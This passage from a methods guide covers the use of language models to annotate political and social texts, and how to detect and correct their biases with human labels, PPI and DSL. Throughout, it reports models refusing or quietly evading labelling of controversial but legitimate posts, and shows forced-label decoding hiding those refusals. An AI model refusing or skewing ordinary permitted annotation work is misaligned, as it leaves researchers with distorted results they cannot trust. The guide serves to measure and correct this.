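Adding a label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), a study of prejudice against autistic people, models could answer −1 for "uncertain or irrelevant" and 0 for "not ableist". They often used the two interchangeably and gave similar reasons for both. Combining two meanings in the −1 label probably made this worse. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) adds an "Unknown" option to logic questions and attributes some abstentions to the prompt.

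Human coders should have the same CANNOT TELL option as the model, so that researchers can check whether the posts the model marks CANNOT TELL were also unclear to people. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) gave people identifying images of digits an "unsure" option, on the grounds that it marks items that are hard for models too.

### How many texts people should label

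Kotte suggests that even 50 to 100 labelled texts, chosen to include every category, can show whether a model would change a study's main claim. A sample this small can detect a large bias but not measure it precisely. If it contains 40 opposing posts and the model misses 12 of them, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

A random sample contains especially few missed cases when the category is rare. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of postings are in the category of interest and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 then contains only about 18 missed postings, and the precision of any correction depends on them. Researchers can find more by sampling more heavily from refused texts and texts labelled NEITHER, where missed opposition is likely to be. They must know every text's chance of selection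 and weight the texts in the analysis to undo the uneven sampling.

When researchers want to detect evasion, it is worth the extra time to have coders label without seeing the model's labels. Coders who are unsure tend to keep the label they see, as the experts who corrected GPT-3.5's labels for the Weibo posts may have done. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's labels for 40 text fragments and later labelled without seeing the model's labels. Working blind took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the researchers went back to showing the labels.

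### Forced labels

Many systems let a programmer restrict a model's output to a list of labels. This prevents formatting errors, but it can also hide refusals, because the model has to output a label even when it would otherwise have refused. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) describes how the program masks every token that can't continue a valid label, so that the output can only come from the remaining tokens.

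Suppose a model labelling the post about nurses gives a probability of 90% to an apology, 6% to NEITHER, 3% to AGAINST and 1% to FOR. Without the restriction, the researcher would probably get the apology and could count it as a refusal. With the restriction, the apology is impossible and the probabilities of the three labels become 60%, 30% and 10%. The most likely output is now NEITHER, which is wrong, and nothing in the dataset shows that the model would have refused.

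In the closest test of this, *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six open models 414 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the answer each model wrote with the answer letter that had the highest probability at the start of the response, which is roughly what a forced choice would record. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 51.4% of the questions in its written responses, and its most probable letter failed to match the written response in up to 66.2% of cases. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all.

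Those questions asked for opinions, which a model may have good reason to withhold. But Wang and colleagues also used MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. In one subject, "moral scenarios", the model judges whether the narrators of two short passages did something clearly wrong, a task much more like annotation. Llama 2 7B refused every question in that subject, but a researcher who read only the letter probabilities would have recorded an answer to each one. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), recommends reading the written answer whenever its rate of mismatch with the letter probabilities is unknown.

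Forcing a model to choose a label seems to do little damage on harmless tasks. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) had four small Qwen models label film reviews positive or negative. Three had the same accuracy with and without the restriction, and the fourth rose from 94.6% to 94.8%. Nothing in this task would prompt a refusal, so the result doesn't carry over to controversial posts.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) tested whether models refrain from using a software tool when they should. For the smallest model, tested in Korean, cutting the answer off after one line lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, and restricting the output to valid answers restored 19.5. The restriction made the answers readable again but didn't improve the model's decisions about when to use the tool.

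None of these experiments forced a model to label political posts it had refused and then checked those labels against human ones. Until someone does, a researcher who restricts the model's output should also run a random sample of the texts without the restriction. If the model apologises for posts in the unrestricted run but labels the same posts NEITHER in the restricted one, those labels are hidden refusals.

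### Changing the prompt

Kotte's audit is the most direct test of whether a different prompt removes these biases. None of its four prompts did so across models, and with every one of them the models still underestimated opposition to abortion. These are the estimated shares of hate speech, for which the true figure was 43.0%:

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
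| Safety | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Depersonalised | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

Letting the model reason briefly before answering helped most. It brought Mistral's estimates closest to the true values on both hate speech and abortion, but gave Qwen its worst estimate on abortion. The depersonalised prompt made Zephyr miss more harmful tweets.

Zephyr's results with the reasoning prompt also show why the estimated share of hateful tweets is a poor guide for choosing a prompt. The proportion of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed fell from 31.6% to 20.2%. Based on the totals, its false alarms must have fallen slightly too, from 68 tweets to about 63. Although both kinds of error fell, the estimate went from exactly right to 4 points too high because they no longer cancelled out.

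Somewhat better evidence supports using clearer codebooks. Atreja and colleagues tested 16 prompt designs on four tasks and collected 362,928 labels. Adding definitions of the categories made ChatGPT more accurate without making it less likely to give a valid label. Asking models to explain their answers produced more valid labels but also changed how often they chose each label, so a lower refusal rate alone doesn't show that a prompt is better. In Casanova and colleagues' study of toxic language, however, better instructions corrected only about a third of the labels that models had got wrong.

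Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong statistical conclusions. This figure understates how much a better prompt can help, because their analysis already adjusted for the model's labelling accuracy, and better prompts work mainly by improving that accuracy.

### Changing the annotator

Another model may refuse less, but researchers have to check that it also labels better. Baumann and colleagues used human labels to pick the best of 18 models for each analysis. GPT-4o was the best choice 49% of the time, and picking the best model each time lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

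Running an open model on the researcher's own computer rules out a provider's filter, and the model stays the same as long as the researcher keeps the files. These are good reasons to use an open model, but it can still be biased; all of Kotte's models were open.

A classifier trained on human labels can't refuse, because it can only return a category. Törnberg writes that training an open model on as few as 50 to 100 labelled examples can give excellent results. The evidence on whether such classifiers outperform prompted models is mixed. Pramanik and colleagues cite a study of Bengali sentiment in which a trained model, BanglaBERT, had an F1 score of 69.4, compared with 61.2 for GPT-4. In Törnberg's study of American senators' tweets, however, GPT-4 easily outperformed a trained BERT. A trained classifier is most attractive when a researcher already has many human labels or is working in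 a language that general models handle badly. Its training labels shouldn't come from a model suspected of bias. Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 models on labels from their four chatbots and report that the bias carried over.

Having people label the refused texts is the most reliable remedy for refusals, and often a cheap one, though it doesn't help with evasion. In the earlier example, a model refuses 15% of posts and labels 28% of all posts AGAINST. In a collection of 100,000 posts, that would leave 15,000 refusals, too many to label by hand, but people could label a random 300 of them. If 240 of those oppose vaccination, so do about 80% of the refused posts, and total opposition is about 28% + 0.15 × 80% = 40%. The margin of error is only about 0.7 points, because the sample is used to estimate just 15% of the collection. Without the 300 labels, the researcher could say only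 that opposition was between 28% and 43%.

### Correcting a percentage for known errors

If people have labelled a random sample of the posts, the researcher can estimate how often the model errs and correct the overall percentage. Suppose a model labels 28% of all posts AGAINST, and the sample shows that it gives this label to 70% of the posts that oppose vaccination and to no others. The 28% is then 70% of the true share, so the true share is 0.28/0.70 = 40%. The 30% of opposing posts that the model missed include any it refused to label.

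With false alarms, the formula is

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the share of opposing posts that the model labels AGAINST and *f* is the share of other posts that it labels AGAINST. If *f* were 5%, the model would label 31% of all posts AGAINST, and the formula would give (0.31 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 40% again. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use the same formula for single labels as a building block of a more general method.

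The correction depends on accurate estimates of *s* and *f*. If the 70% comes from 100 opposing posts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 35% to 46%. Errors in the estimates have a larger effect when *s* and *f* are close together. On hate speech, Mistral found 94.9% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 60.4% of the others. The formula turns its estimate of 75.2% into the correct 43%, which is guaranteed when the error rates come from the same tweets. A researcher who had used a small sample and estimated the false alarm rate at 65% would have arrived at 34%.

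Researchers must also correct each group with its own error rates. In the earlier comparison of two forums, true opposition was 45% in forum A and 40% in forum B, but the model evaded more often in forum A and estimated 31.5% and 36%. Dividing each estimate by that forum's detection rate, 70% for A and 90% for B, gives the true figures. Dividing both by the pooled rate of about 79% gives 40% and 45%, which still wrongly ranks forum B above forum A.

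### Combining model labels with a hand-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the model's result for the whole collection and adds the average difference (human minus model) between the labels in the hand-labelled sample. Researchers don't have to estimate *s* and *f* separately. Say a model labels 28% of 10,000 posts AGAINST. In a random sample of 500, people label 205 posts AGAINST (41%) and the model labels 142 (28.4%). The difference is 12.6 percentage points, so the estimate is 28 + 12.6 = 40.6%.

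| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 28.0% | ±0.9 points |
| 500 human labels only | 41.0% | ±4.3 points |
| Both, with PPI | 40.6% | ±3.0 points |

PPI has a wider margin of error than the model's labels alone because it includes the uncertainty of the correction. It is still more precise than the human labels alone. Matching its precision without the model would take about 1,000 human labels.

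The model's labels help only if they track the human ones fairly well. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies them by a weight, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains. A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) does something similar for each text, which makes it convenient for regressions. It uses the hand-labelled sample to train a predictor of the human label from the model's label and other recorded facts, such as a post's length. Texts without a human label keep the predicted value. For hand-labelled texts, DSL subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by the text's probability of being selected for hand-labelling, and adds the result to the prediction.

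An opposing post (human label 1) might have a prediction of 0.3 and a 5% chance of selection. If it isn't selected, its value is 0.3. If it is, its value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.05 = 14.3. That is absurd for a single post, but the average over many such posts is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, which is correct. A poor prediction would still give the correct average, but the values would vary more and the final estimate would be less precise.

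Neither method requires assumptions about how the model errs, so both work for evasion and refusal. They do need correct human labels for a sample that the researcher drew with known probabilities, giving every text some chance of selection. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses mistakes in the human labels.

A study can easily violate the sampling requirement by validating only the texts that the model labelled. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that PPI is known to fail when human labels are missing not at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts and 150 refusals, the model labelled the other 850 perfectly. A sample drawn only from those 850 would show no errors, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 32.9% instead of 40%. If the sample includes refused posts, the researcher can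 code every refusal as "not AGAINST", and the correction will adjust for the errors this introduces.

### How well the corrections perform

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on four datasets: product reviews, misinformation, biographies and offensive German tweets. BERT, DeepSeek v3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the texts. The paper measures how close each method's regression results came to those obtained with expert labels for every text.

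Averaged over the datasets, PPI came closer than the sampled expert labels alone at every sample size. DSL usually came closer still, but it did worse than both on the misinformation data, and the researchers couldn't find out why. They always used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 21 ways of using human labels, including DSL and confidence-driven inference, which sends people more of the texts that the model probably got wrong. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false differences between groups in 30% to 38% of cases where there was none. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was around 10%, and confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5%. But the corrected methods missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected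 mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%.

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the right answer, while Baumann and colleagues counted how many results fell on the correct side of the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues also didn't test plain PPI, the more consistent method in the other study. These differences may not explain the whole disagreement. A researcher with several hundred human labels should at least report the result from those labels alone next to the corrected one. If the corrected estimate is no more precise, adding the model's labels didn't help.

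### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Researchers still need human labels even if they take a vote among several models, because models with similar safety training may well have trouble with the same posts. Suppose three models each miss 30% of opposing posts. If their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would miss 21.6%, which is better but still a large bias. If all three evade the same angry posts, the vote still misses 30%, even though the models agree perfectly.

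The four chatbots tested by Pramanik and colleagues agreed most of the time because they nearly always chose "No", "Neutral" or "Other". The researchers call this a "label agreement illusion". On sarcasm, agreement corrected for chance was −0.001, so the chatbots agreed no more often than if each had assigned its few "Yes" labels at random.

Egami and Shin show that researchers can correct for errors without gold labels if they have at least three sets of labels whose errors are unrelated, given the true label and the recorded features of the text. They recommend using models from different families and offer statistical checks of the assumption that the errors are unrelated. But they acknowledge that it fails if the models share a source of error that the recorded features don't capture. A shared tendency to avoid labelling opposition could be such a source, and researchers would need human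 labels to measure its size directly.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* treats disagreement as an informative but imperfect sign that a text is ambiguous. Researchers can use it to decide which texts people should read first, as long as they also sample texts on which the models agree.

### What a paper should report

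Readers need to know which model produced the labels and when. Törnberg advises using one fixed version throughout a project and avoiding chatbots' web pages, where the researcher can't control the version or the settings. An update to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* reports that a partner company ran the study's commercial models on its own computers, and that they performed very differently from the public versions. A version name may therefore not be enough, and a paper should also give the provider, the dates of the requests and any filter settings.

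Researchers should also report the full prompt, the label list, the settings, the rule for extracting labels and whether the program restricted the model's output. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to register these choices before the analysis, report every combination of model and prompt they tried, and release both the human and model labels.

Repeating one prompt can't show how much the result depends on that prompt. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using twelve versions of the task. Median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 when a model repeated the same version and 0.76 between versions. The study recommends trying several defensible versions and reporting the spread of results. Kotte likewise suggests using at least two combinations of model and prompt.

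Researchers can report most of the information about refusals in a short paragraph, such as this one for an invented study: "We requested labels for 10,000 posts from 3 to 5 March 2026 and did not repeat failed requests. The model refused 312 posts, the provider's filter blocked 41, and 67 outputs contained no valid label. Two coders who had not seen the outputs labelled a random 500 of the 10,000 posts. The model labelled 65% of the opposing posts correctly and 20% as neutral. It labelled 88% of the supportive posts correctly and 8% as neutral."
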